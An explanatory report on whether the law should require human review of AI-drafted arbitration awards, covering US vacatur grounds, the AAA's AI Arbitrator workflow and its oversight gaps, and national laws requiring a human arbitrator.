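# Human review of arbitration awards produced with AI: whether the law should require it and what makes it meaningful

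## What is an arbitration award, and why does it matter who decides it?

Arbitration is a way of settling a legal dispute outside the public courts. The parties present their evidence and arguments to one or more private decision-makers, called arbitrators. The arbitrators' ruling, called an award, binds both sides. Courts enforce awards and rarely reopen them. Businesses use arbitration for commercial and international trade disputes, and many companies include it in their contracts with customers and staff. Arbitration and mediation are the two most common forms of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), the general term for settling disputes out of court.

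AI tools have begun to do parts of the arbitrator's work. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of arbitration services, now offers a tool that drafts awards in low-value construction cases for a human arbitrator to review and issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Lawmakers, courts and arbitral institutions disagree about whether the law should require a human arbitrator and what that person must do. Much of the disagreement arises because a court can do little once an award exists.

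### From the clause to the judgment

An arbitration begins with an agreement, either a clause in a contract signed before any dispute exists or a separate agreement made after one arises. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 (FAA) makes both kinds enforceable, except on grounds that would invalidate any contract.

The next step is to appoint an arbitrator. Under the FAA (*Title 9—Arbitration*, 2024), the parties follow the method in their agreement. If the agreement has no method, or one side will not cooperate, a court appoints the arbitrator. A single arbitrator hears the case unless the agreement provides otherwise. State law can add duties. In California, a proposed neutral arbitrator has ten days to disclose anything that could raise a reasonable doubt about their impartiality, and either party may then disqualify them.

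The arbitrator can summon witnesses and documents and may hold a hearing much like a short trial. Other cases rely on documents alone, including the construction cases that the AAA's tool handles. The arbitrator then issues the award, often with written reasons.

If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award. The FAA gives the winner a year to apply, and the court "must grant" confirmation unless it finds one of a few listed defects. A confirmed award has the same force as a judgment in a lawsuit. The New York Convention of 1958 requires countries to enforce awards made in other countries. The seat of the arbitration, its legal home, determines which country's law governs the procedure and which country's courts can cancel the award.

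In a recent case, Jules, a former employee of the Chateau Marmont hotel in Los Angeles, sued the hotelier André Balazs and related companies in federal court in New York for unlawful termination. His employment contract contained an arbitration clause, so the judge paused the lawsuit and sent the dispute to an arbitrator, who ruled against Jules. The defendants then asked the same court to confirm the award, which was for $34,500, according to Fox Rothschild's *US Supreme Court Decides That Federal Courts Have Jurisdiction to Vacate* (2026). In May 2026 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a court that has paused a suit for arbitration may confirm or cancel the resulting award, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Jurisdiction to Enforce Arbitration Awards* (2026). The Supreme Court was deciding only which court could confirm the award, not whether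 the arbitrator had been right about the firing.

### Why a mistake usually stands

Lawyers call cancelling an award "setting aside" or, in the United States, "vacating". The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) allows it on four grounds: someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means; an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial; an arbitrator's misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence, prejudiced a party; or the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Getting the law or the facts wrong is not a ground for vacating an award, though a court can correct an obvious miscalculation or a defect of form. The losing party has three months to challenge the award.

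Even a contract cannot let a court overturn an award for legal error under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA). Hall Street, a landlord, and its tenant Mattel were already in court over a polluted site in Oregon when they agreed to arbitrate whether the lease required Mattel to cover the clean-up costs. Their agreement told the court to overturn the award if the arbitrator's conclusions of law were wrong. The arbitrator found for Mattel, reasoning that a state law on testing drinking water concerned human health and so was not one of the environmental laws the lease covered. The trial judge considered this a legal error and vacated the award, and the arbitrator then found for Hall Street. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the judge could not use the FAA's streamlined procedure to overturn an award for legal error, because the Act's list of grounds is exclusive. Justice Souter wrote in the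 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that those grounds concern extreme conduct, and that fraud and a mistake of law "are not cut from the same cloth". The Court left open other routes to review, including state law. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought it perverse to refuse a review clause that the parties had fairly negotiated and a judge had approved.

The Court was blunter in *Oxford Health v. Sutter* (2013). Justice Kagan wrote that an arbitrator's "grave error" is not enough to overturn an award if the arbitrator was "arguably construing" the contract. The potential for such mistakes, she wrote in a line quoted by Courthouse News, "is the price of agreeing to arbitration". SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* noted that it may be enough for an arbitrator merely to state that a finding rests on the agreement, even if the supporting analysis is implausible. Any competent drafting tool can write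 such a statement.

Several federal appeals courts also recognise "manifest disregard of the law" as a ground for vacating an award. As the arbitrator Dana Welch explains in *A trial lawyer's guide to vacatur* (2026), the challenger must prove that the legal rule was well defined and that the arbitrator knew it and deliberately refused to apply it. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to facts when it upheld an award of fees that was inconsistent with an earlier agreement. It did so because the point was not so obvious that the arbitrator must have known it. An arbitrator who signs an AI draft without noticing that it misstates the law has not knowingly disregarded the law, so this ground becomes harder to prove the more carelessly the arbitrator reads the draft. Whether such an arbitrator has exceeded their powers by letting a machine decide is a separate question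 that courts have barely begun to consider.

Challenges to awards therefore usually fail. Welch reports that between about 2.4% and 18% of petitions to vacate succeed, depending on the ground, with "exceeded powers" the most successful. For international awards, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* uses US federal court dockets to count 960 petitions filed between 2011 and 2019. Judges accepted a substantive challenge in 5.7% of the contested petitions and 3.3% of all petitions. In a collection of judgments from many countries, courts rejected 75% of applications to set an award aside, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the American count also includes petitions to confirm. Legal databases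 also leave out many routine confirmations, so studies that rely on them tend to make awards look less secure than they are. None of these figures shows how many awards contain errors, because courts mostly decline to look for them.

David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government he doubted that citing a case an AI tool had made up "would be enough" on its own to overturn an award.

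Finality benefits the parties. Court proceedings with appeals can take years, while the average arbitration ends in less than one, and the California Supreme Court has described the arbitrator's decision as "the end, not the beginning, of the dispute". Finality also protects human errors as fully as AI errors, so it is not evidence that AI makes more of them. But it means the arbitrator has to catch errors before signing, because there is normally nobody to catch them afterward.

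### Who agreed to pay that price

Justice Kagan's "price of agreeing" fits Hall Street and Mattel well enough, since both companies had lawyers and negotiated the terms of their arbitration, including the standard of review. It fits a consumer or a new employee much less well. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 940* (2024), a bill to tighten the state's arbitration rules, summarizes the dispute. Supporters regard arbitration as cheaper and faster than overburdened courts. Critics answer that a company puts the clause into its standard contract, often picks the arbitration provider too, and will return with more cases, whereas the customer will not. Senator Thomas Umberg, the bill's author, said that employers who use the same arbitrator repeatedly win more often, and pay lower damages, than employers appearing before one for the first time. He was arguing for his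 own bill, which business groups and the arbitration industry opposed, but the imbalance in who chooses the forum exists whether or not his figures are right.

AI widens the gap between commercial parties, who can bargain over whether and how their arbitrator may use it, and employees who must accept an arbitration clause to get a job, whatever its terms on AI, and even if it has none. This gap will become a practical concern if, as the AAA expects, its AI tool eventually expands into consumer and employment disputes.

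### Arbitrators and mediators

A common proposal is that a "certified arbitrator or mediator" should issue the final ruling whenever AI has helped to produce it. But arbitrators and mediators do different jobs, and someone acting as a mediator cannot issue a ruling. A mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement and has no power to impose one. The model law on mediation from UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations body for international trade law, includes this limit in its definition of mediation. Under the model law, a mediator may propose terms at any stage, but the parties are bound by the settlement agreement that they themselves conclude.

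The confusion probably comes partly from a hybrid called med-arb, in which the parties agree to try mediation first and go to arbitration if it fails. Sometimes a new person takes over as arbitrator. In the version that the American Arbitration Association's *Single-Neutral Dual-Role Processes* describes as "switching hats", the mediator becomes the arbitrator, hears the case and issues a binding award. UNCITRAL's model law forbids that switch unless the parties agree to it.

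Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Med-Arb vs. Arbitration vs. Mediation* points out a problem with a mediator becoming the arbitrator. People tell a mediator things in private that they would never tell a judge, and the neutral may struggle to "unlearn" them. A rarer variant, arb-med, reverses the order. The arbitrator writes the award, seals it, and then tries to mediate, so confidences from the mediation cannot influence the ruling. A law on AI and final rulings concerns arbitrators, so it covers a mediator only if they are also appointed as arbitrator.

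### A ladder of AI involvement

"Using AI" in an arbitration can mean anything from sorting exhibits to settling the outcome, and a rule that suits one use may make no sense for another. The uses can be ranked by how close they come to deciding the case. In the examples, a builder claims $40,000 from a property owner for an unpaid invoice, and the owner replies that the work was late.

| Rung | What the AI tool does | In the building dispute |
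|---|---|---|
| Administration | Schedules, sorts and formats | Puts the exhibits in date order |
| Summarising | Condenses what the parties submitted | Turns 300 pages of emails into a two-page chronology |
| Legal research | Finds statutes and past decisions | Lists cases on late completion |
| Analysis of issues | Assesses evidence and arguments | Concludes that the owner complained about the delay too late |
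| Drafting the award | Writes the ruling and its reasons | Produces a draft ordering the owner to pay $40,000 |
| Deciding | Fixes the outcome with no person needing to act | Sends both sides a binding order |

Practitioners are much less comfortable with arbitrators using AI to judge a case than to summarise it. For its *International Arbitration Survey* (2025), the law firm White & Case asked which tasks arbitrators may properly hand to AI, assuming they oversee the process and review the output. Summaries of submissions or evidence were acceptable to 66% of respondents, but only 31% accepted AI assessing the merits and 23% accepted it drafting the reasoning. By contrast, 60% had no objection to AI writing the procedural parts of an award. *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a reason for keeping AI out of the reasoning: "The parties have bargained for those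 reasons, not for AI's."

In the survey, 77% of respondents approved of using AI to calculate damages and costs, the highest approval for any use, because they saw the task as mathematics. But every damages expert White & Case interviewed had deep reservations about this use, because nobody can check the method or assumptions behind the number.

Even the lower rungs carry some risk. One respondent made the strong objection that "summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making". If the chronology in the building dispute omits the owner's first complaint, an arbitrator who works from the chronology will decide the case without considering that complaint, and no one will have broken a rule about who drafts or decides. Cameron's article also describes a late-2024 survey of the National Academy of Arbitrators in which 87% of the 219 respondents used no AI in their work.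 The figure is a poor guide to current practice, because the Academy's members are well over 70 on average and the field has changed quickly in the two years since.

### What can go wrong with a human present

Most proposals for the upper rungs rely on a human in the loop, a person who must act on an AI output before it takes effect. In the building dispute, the draft order is not binding until the arbitrator issues it.

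That arrangement leaves open how well the person does the job. Rubber-stamping means approving the output without examining it independently, as when an arbitrator scrolls to the last paragraph of the draft, sees a plausible sum and signs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It is harder to spot because it affects people who are trying to do the job well. For example, an arbitrator may read the whole file, including the email in which the owner complained in good time, but dismiss the email as a minor detail because the draft has already described the complaint as late.

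Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that an award's enforceability under the FAA is questionable without a human "ultimately signing off" on it. Both of these arbitrators would pass that test if it is taken literally.

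## How are arbitration awards produced with AI today?

Most of the public detail about AI-drafted awards concerns a single product, the AAA's AI Arbitrator, which went live on 3 November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI tool a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. The tool does almost all the work short of deciding the case, and a human arbitrator signs the award. Some arbitrators also use AI on their own initiative, but outsiders know much less about that.

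### What the AI Arbitrator handles

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) built the tool for construction disputes between two parties, with no hearing or live witnesses. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), by two construction lawyers, explains that these cases tend to be small and fairly standard, and that conventional arbitration can cost too much to be worthwhile. A builder's claim for a $40,000 invoice would fit. The platform takes only claims for money, according to the AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026. It also refuses binding cases in California, where a law restricting arbitrators' use of AI takes effect in January 2027.

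The tool has since moved beyond construction disputes. In mid-July 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* described a construction service with a planned expansion. By early December, the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, also offered the tool for commercial disputes, though still only for cases with two parties and decided on documents alone.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained the tool on its own past construction awards. Their number is usually given as more than 1,500, as in Akin's *International Arbitration*, though the Law360 article gives about 1,400 cases. The AAA's leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) contrasts this material with "generic legal text". Human experts then labelled examples to refine the output. According to the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the tool also uses retrieval-augmented generation,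 which means that it looks up relevant passages in a fixed collection of documents and writes from those.

According to the Law360 article, expansion to other fields could be difficult because a large stock of cases that arbitrators decided on documents alone is unusual, and other fields may not have one. The AAA's product page now invites commercial cases but gives no figure for commercial awards in the training material.

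A claimant pays $2,500 to file, and a respondent who brings a counterclaim pays another $2,500. That sum covers the AAA's administration and the human arbitrator's pay. For the builder, it would be about 6% of the amount in dispute.

### What the parties see and can correct

Both sides must agree to use the tool. The respondent has ten business days to agree, and if they refuse, the AAA refunds the claimant and moves the case to its ordinary arbitration service when the contract calls for AAA arbitration. Parties can ask for a non-binding advisory award. The platform selected a binding award by default until the July 2026 update, and users now have to choose.

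Under the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties agree that the AI Arbitrator will make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in force at the launch, described the human's task as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing", without mentioning revision. The arbitrator already had the power to rewrite the draft, so the change clarified the job and did not enlarge it. On its product page, the AAA says that the tool does not make case decisions on its own. The rules and the product page can both be accurate, but how much their descriptions differ in practice depends on how much of the preliminary decision the human arbitrator keeps.

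Once both sides have joined the case, the claimant has ten business days to submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The respondent then has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. A respondent with a counterclaim gets a final reply. The tool and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties have filed. That restriction probably reduces the risk that the tool will introduce an invented court case, but it does not keep out an invented case cited in a party's own brief. The case goes ahead even if one side files nothing, so the tool may have to work from a one-sided record.

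The AI tool then summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can confirm or edit the summary. Next it produces a narrative of the case, a list of key issues and a timeline, and the parties can comment on these for the arbitrator's benefit.

In the building dispute, an owner whose first emailed complaint is missing from the timeline can point out the omission before the arbitrator relies on the timeline. Ordinary arbitration has no close equivalent to this safeguard, since parties seldom see their arbitrator's working notes. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than a typical AAA case.

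But the parties see only the summaries and the final award that the human issues, not the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the timeline includes the email and the tool then concludes that the email's wording was too vague to count as a complaint, the owner has no chance to answer. Parties to ordinary arbitrations don't usually see drafts either, but here the only person who can catch an error in the reasoning is an arbitrator who didn't write it.

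### What the arbitrator sees and can change

The AI Arbitrator proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to review, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, and then selects one human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) national roster. That person has a duty of disclosure much like the one in California law. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the tool selects another. The product page names 17 arbitrators, and the AAA gives those who take these cases special training in reviewing AI analyses, according to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

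The arbitrator works in a part of the platform called the Award Builder, which the parties cannot open. The AI first presents its summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit. It then analyzes each issue. The arbitrator gives feedback on these analyses, and can change one and have the tool regenerate it. A chatbot answers the arbitrator's questions about the filed documents. After the arbitrator deals with the issues and the sums, the tool drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages, legal fees and division of costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

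Formally, the arbitrator can change everything, but the AI is the first to propose which issues matter, which evidence bears on them, and who should win and why. The AAA's published workflow has no step at which the arbitrator records a view of the case before reading the AI's analysis. The rules require arbitrators to be diligent and to act in good faith, but they do not expressly instruct them to read the exhibits. A conscientious arbitrator will read them anyway, but one who reads only the AI's summaries, analysis and draft could still complete every step.

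The software makes real revision easier by regenerating the analysis when an arbitrator rejects the AI's conclusion, so the arbitrator does not have to rewrite it by hand. It also requires the arbitrator to give feedback on the key issues before moving on to the amounts.

That second feature did not always work. In July 2026 the AAA fixed a fault that had let arbitrators skip the required feedback, and another that had let the award stage draw on an issue analysis before the tool had finished it. The chatbot had sometimes returned the same answer about different documents. The AAA also listed faults it had not yet fixed, including one that in some cases could make the page of case highlights wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page would believe that the builder had offered no argument.

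The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the AAA extends that date only in unusual circumstances. The AI's drafting and the arbitrator's review must both fit into those five days, which may be plenty for a small file if the arbitrator is free that week. Pay may limit the review more than time does. Even if the whole $2,500 went to the arbitrator, it would cover five hours at an illustrative rate of $500 an hour, and some of it goes to the AAA. After the arbitrator signs, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot revisit the decision itself.

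### What it saves, and how often anyone has used it

As of March 2026, four months after its launch, the tool had not produced any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA does not appear to have published any count of cases or awards since then.

Figures for time and cost savings have nevertheless circulated since before the launch. Bridget Mary McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, gave a projection in an interview for LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). The AAA then published figures itself, and law firms such as Gowling WLG passed on different ones.

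| Date | Published by | Time saved | Cost saved | Basis or scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | American Arbitration Association | 20–25% | 35% or more | Documents-only construction cases |
| 13 October 2025 | American Arbitration Association | 20–25% | 35% or more | "Early testing" |
| 2025 | Gowling WLG | 20–35% | 30–50% | AAA estimate |
| May 2026 | Quinn Emanuel | 20–25% and up | 35–45% | AAA claim, against ordinary documents-only arbitration |
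| July 2026 | American Arbitration Association | Up to 25% | 35% or more | Construction cases |
| December 2026 | American Arbitration Association | 20–25% | 35–45% | Construction and commercial cases |

The AAA's figures date back to "early testing" in October 2025, before the tool had taken a live case. No award existed as late as March 2026, so the figures circulating until then cannot have come from completed cases. On its current product page, the AAA attributes similar construction figures to "early results" without saying how many cases or tests they are based on. It now also applies the percentages to commercial disputes, which the tool had been handling for less than five months.

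The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that case time can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. That is a cut of 40–50%, about double the AAA's published percentage. Under the rules, if both sides use all the time they are allowed, the response, the three main submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the feedback stage. The platform brings the next deadline forward when a party files early, so much of any gain in speed may come from parties filing early and not from the AI.

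It is also unclear which costs the AAA is counting. If the saving refers only to the AAA's charges and the arbitrator's pay, a $2,500 fee that is 35–45% cheaper implies a conventional price of roughly $3,850 to $4,550. If it also includes the parties' legal fees, the comparison is much harder to check. Part of the saving presumably comes from arbitrators spending fewer hours on each case, and that part will shrink the more thoroughly they review the record.

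### What the AAA has not published

The AAA does not appear to have published data that would show how the human review works, such as how long arbitrators spend on a case and how often they open the underlying documents, edit the draft, or reverse the outcome the AI recommended. Travers Smith, another law firm, remarked that parties would be interested to know, case by case, whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA says in *AI Arbitrator*, its introduction to a video on oversight, that it evaluates the tool for reliability and potential bias, but it does not give the results there.

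Some of this information should be easy to collect, because the arbitrator edits the issues, comments on the analyses and revises the draft inside the AAA's software. The platform could log each change and the time between opening a draft and signing it, but it isn't publicly known whether it does. A high rate of changes wouldn't prove that the review was good, and a low rate could mean that the drafts were good. But if arbitrators approved nearly every draft within minutes, the parties would want to know before agreeing to the process.

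A losing party that suspects rubber-stamping has almost no way to prove it. It never receives the draft, so it cannot compare the draft with the signed award. Under the rules, the parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in a court case about the arbitration. A party can ask for copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential. These limits keep deliberation confidential, which is normal in arbitration and protects arbitrators from pressure.

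### Arbitrators who use AI on their own

The AI Arbitrator at least has written rules, and both parties know they have agreed to use it. Human arbitrators also use AI in ordinary cases, with whatever tool they prefer. The AAA's July 2026 overview mentions legal products such as Clearbrief for checking citations and summarising the record, and notes that some arbitrators may use tools not designed for legal work.

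When arbitrators use third-party AI tools on their own, the parties get no AI summary to correct and often no notice. The AAA says arbitrators should generally disclose such a tool when it materially affects the process or the reasoning behind the decision, which leaves the arbitrator to judge what is material. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot for a chronology might consider that clerical work and tell nobody. Disputes about such use have started to reach the courts. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first such case according to Bloomberg Government, a party asked a judge to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role.

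Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many awards arbitrators now draft with AI. The National Academy of Arbitrators survey is too old to provide one, and White & Case asked what people find acceptable rather than what arbitrators do.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) published the most recent survey, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), in September with the legal research company Jus Mundi. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who do not. This comparison can't confirm the title's implication that experience creates trust, because people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The AAA also has a product to sell. Even if experience does build trust, the effect on the quality of review could be good or bad, since regular users may have learned where the tools fail or may have stopped looking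 for errors.

### Decisions with no human arbitrator

No large arbitral institution appears to offer a binding decision without a human arbitrator. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) compares the AAA with two other bodies that have published AI frameworks and concludes that the AAA has gone furthest. Even at the AAA, a person still signs the award. The AAA's competitor JAMS offers AI transcription and, according to Bloomberg Government, has only issued guidelines for cases that involve AI systems.

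The AAA does sell a nonbinding AI decision that no arbitrator reviews. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, lets one party upload its side of a dispute and receive a simulated ruling, which it can use to decide whether to settle or how to argue. The American Arbitration Association (2026) said that the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel reports that the AAA hopes this low-stakes trial will make parties more comfortable using the AI Arbitrator in a live dispute.

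The two products are therefore technically similar. The AI Arbitrator hears from both sides and includes a human at the final step, while the simulator does neither. Two companies could agree in a contract to accept an AI ruling as final, but whether a court would enforce that ruling as an arbitration award is a legal question.

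## Does arbitration law already require a human arbitrator?

Suppose the builder and the owner agree that an AI tool will rule on the $40,000 invoice and that nobody will review the ruling. Start-ups have begun to market this kind of service, as the lawyer David L. Evans notes in *The Silicon Arbiter—Part I* (2026). Whether a court would enforce the ruling depends partly on the country. A few arbitration laws require arbitrators to be human. Many others, including the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), don't define "arbitrator", and lawyers disagree about whether a machine can be one.

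### Laws that name a human being

The best-known rule is article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Légifrance's *Article 1450* (2011). It allows only a "personne physique" (a natural person, meaning a human being) with the full exercise of their rights to act as arbitrator. If the parties name a company or other legal entity, that entity may only organise the arbitration. Parties therefore can't avoid the requirement for a human arbitrator by appointing the company that runs an AI tool.

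France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), relied on article 1450 in a case where a commercial court in Saint-Denis had appointed an organisation as arbitrator. The Ministère de la Justice explained in its consultation on reform, *Consultation publique sur le projet de décret réformant le droit de l’arbitrage* (2025), that the rule's purpose was to guarantee the arbitrator's probity. The rule had nothing to do with machines when the government wrote it.

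A decree of August 2026 leaves the rule in place. According to Jones Day's *Decree 2026-741* (2026), article 1450 will refer expressly to arbitration centres from January 2027, but their functions will not change. The decree also defines an award, for the first time in the code, as an act by which the arbitral tribunal finally disposes of all or part of the dispute. Tribunals may issue awards electronically, and Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire de présentation du décret n° 2026-741 du 6 août 2026* (2026) explains that an electronic award in a domestic case needs a qualified electronic signature, the most secure kind. Under EU law only a natural person can create an electronic signature, so this requirement also assumes a human arbitrator.

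But article 1450 covers only domestic arbitration. Légifrance's *Article 1506* (2011) lists the provisions that also apply to international cases, and it skips from article 1449 to article 1452. The ministry's circular describes several additions to that list in 2026, but article 1450 is not among them. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, two of the practitioners in Er, Smiley and colleagues' *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2025), warn that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator. For France, that is true of a domestic dispute, such as a Lyon builder suing a Lyon owner, but not of a dispute over cross-border trade, even if the parties arbitrate in Paris.

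The table compares the operative words of French law with those of some other laws. The Dutch text is from *Dutch Arbitration Act*, the Netherlands Arbitration Institute's (NAI) English translation.

| Law | Operative words | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| France, Code of Civil Procedure, article 1450 | Only "une personne physique" may act as arbitrator | Domestic arbitration |
| Netherlands, Code of Civil Procedure, article 1023 | "Any natural person of legal capacity may be appointed as arbitrator" | Arbitrations seated in the Netherlands |
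| Portugal, Voluntary Arbitration Act, article 9(1) | "O árbitro deve ser uma pessoa singular" (the arbitrator must be a natural person) | Arbitrations seated in Portugal |
| Scotland, Arbitration (Scotland) Act 2010, rule 3 | "Only an individual may act as an arbitrator" | Arbitrations seated in Scotland |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, article 12(1) | "When a person is approached" about a possible appointment, he must disclose possible conflicts | Countries that have adopted it |
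| United States, Federal Arbitration Act, section 5 | A court appoints "an arbitrator or arbitrators or umpire" | Interstate and foreign commerce |

Evans reports that under Dutch law arbitrators "must" be natural persons. The translation only identifies who may serve, so the reader has to infer that nobody and nothing else can. That is the natural reading, but the French, Portuguese and Scottish texts don't depend on an inference.

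### Laws that leave the word undefined

The UNCITRAL Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template that dozens of countries have adopted, defines an arbitral tribunal as "a sole arbitrator or a panel of arbitrators" and does not define "arbitrator". Its drafters plainly had people in mind. They used "person" and "he", required candidates to disclose anything that could raise doubts about their impartiality, and required arbitrators to sign the award. But none of these provisions forbids a non-human arbitrator, so a judge in a Model Law country would have to decide whether the drafters' assumption that arbitrators are human amounts to a legal requirement.

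Evans cites a survey of 11 jurisdictions by Robert Walters, which found that no statute clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. Evans regards this as part of an international consensus that arbitrators must be human. The finding is thin evidence for that, because legislators who had never imagined a robot arbitrator had no reason to permit or forbid one. The laws that do require a natural person could even support the opposite conclusion, since they show that a legislature can easily write the rule when it wants one.

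### The argument that AI alone cannot make an award

Evans argues that US courts cannot confirm a ruling made by AI alone, even if both parties knowingly agreed to it. He assumes that their agreement is a valid contract and considers only whether the result is an "award" under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA).

His method is textualism, which gives a statute's words the ordinary meaning they had when the legislature passed it. He relies on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to federal agencies. In *The Silicon Arbiter—Part II* (2026), he also cites *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), in which the Court gave words in the FAA the meaning they had in 1925.

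Dictionaries from that period define an arbitrator as a person, including *Black's Law Dictionary* of 1910 ("a private, disinterested person") and *Webster's* of 1913 ("a person"). The FAA's procedures fit that meaning. Section 7, for example, lets arbitrators summon witnesses "to attend before them", and Evans doubts that anyone can attend before a computer program.

Evans gives most weight to section 10, which contains the four grounds for vacating an award. He argues that words such as "corruption", "partiality" and "misconduct" presuppose someone capable of choosing to do wrong. Nobody can bribe an AI tool, and it has no hidden loyalty to a party. But it can reproduce a bias in its training data or cite a case that doesn't exist, and Evans thinks neither would count as partiality or misconduct. He calls this a "vacatur gap", because the only checks Congress provided don't cover a machine's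 typical errors. He concludes that Congress wrote the Act for human arbitrators.

Evans accepts that people can settle a dispute however they like, even by tossing a coin or consulting an astrologer, and that their contract would bind them to the answer. But a court wouldn't confirm the coin toss as an arbitration award, and he thinks the same is true of a ruling by AI alone.

Evans also has constitutional doubts, because confirmation turns a private ruling into a court judgment that the state will enforce. He draws on *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult an algorithm's risk score as long as they exercised their own judgment. Evans concedes that the Constitution generally does not govern private arbitration and that criminal sentencing involves different rights, so the case gives only modest support to his reading of the FAA.

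### The argument from freedom of contract

The case for enforcing AI rulings starts from the Supreme Court's repeated description of arbitration as a matter of consent. Evans mainly discusses the work of Imre Szalai, a law professor who interprets the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) in light of its purpose. Merchants' organisations campaigned for the Act because they wanted quick and inexpensive private rulings, and two companies that choose an AI tool today want the same thing. Another scholar, Dimitrios Ioannidis, argues that nothing in federal arbitration law prohibits AI arbitrators and that the parties' choice should decide the matter.

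The statute's wording also gives this side some support. Under section 5 (U.S. Code, *Appointment of arbitrators or umpire*, 2023), if an agreement contains a method of naming an arbitrator, "such method shall be followed". The builder and the owner could argue that they named the AI tool and that the court must respect their choice.

Evans replies that if parties cannot add a ground for vacating an award, as *Hall Street* held, they cannot widen the meaning of "arbitrator" either. But the clause in *Hall Street* tried to tell a judge how to review an award, whereas a clause appointing an AI tool concerns the parties' own procedure. Justice Souter's opinion in the same case acknowledged that parties can tailor many features of arbitration, "including the way arbitrators are chosen, what their qualifications should be". The decision therefore supports Evans less than he suggests, although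 a choice of qualifications still presupposes an arbitrator who can have them.

In *Baravati v. Josephthal* (1994), appeals court judge Richard Posner wrote that parties could choose whatever procedures they wanted short of trial by battle or ordeal "or, more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". He was joking, and the remark didn't affect the outcome, but even he suspected that consent could not turn every decision-maker into an arbitrator.

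### Which reading fits the statute better

The text of the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) undermines some of Evans's evidence. He writes that section 9 requires awards to be "in writing" and "signed by the arbitrators", but section 9 contains no such requirement. The FAA requires arbitrators' signatures in section 7, on summonses to witnesses. He also points to the human pronouns in section 5, which refers to the appointed arbitrators as "he or they". But the same section refers to a party that fails "to avail himself" of the agreed method, and that party is often a company, so the pronouns are weak evidence that an arbitrator must be human.

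The vacatur gap is also smaller than Evans claims. Section 10 covers awards "procured by" fraud. If the builder forges a delivery receipt and the AI tool accepts it, the builder has committed the fraud, so it doesn't matter that the tool has no intentions. An AI ruling that decides a claim nobody submitted, or that is too indefinite to enforce, could fall under the fourth ground even if nobody meant to break a rule. The grounds of partiality and misconduct fit a machine much less well. Even there, AI and human arbitrators differ less than Evans implies, because courts already leave most human mistakes of law and fact alone.

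Evans also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency exercises powers of vast economic and political importance. He acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally constrains agencies but argues that its logic extends to courts. That extension is hard to justify in a dispute about a private contract, where no agency is claiming any power.

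Evans's best evidence is the word "person" in the old dictionaries. Supporters of AI arbitration can answer that a fixed meaning may still cover new things. The sentence about fixed meaning that Evans quotes from *Loper Bright* comes from an earlier case, *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), where the Court added that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world". But a new thing must still fit the word's meaning. A 1925 rule about vehicles can apply to an electric car because an electric car is a vehicle, whereas an AI tool isn't a person. A federal statute, the Dictionary Act, extends "person" to companies and similar bodies unless the context indicates otherwise, but its list doesn't include software.

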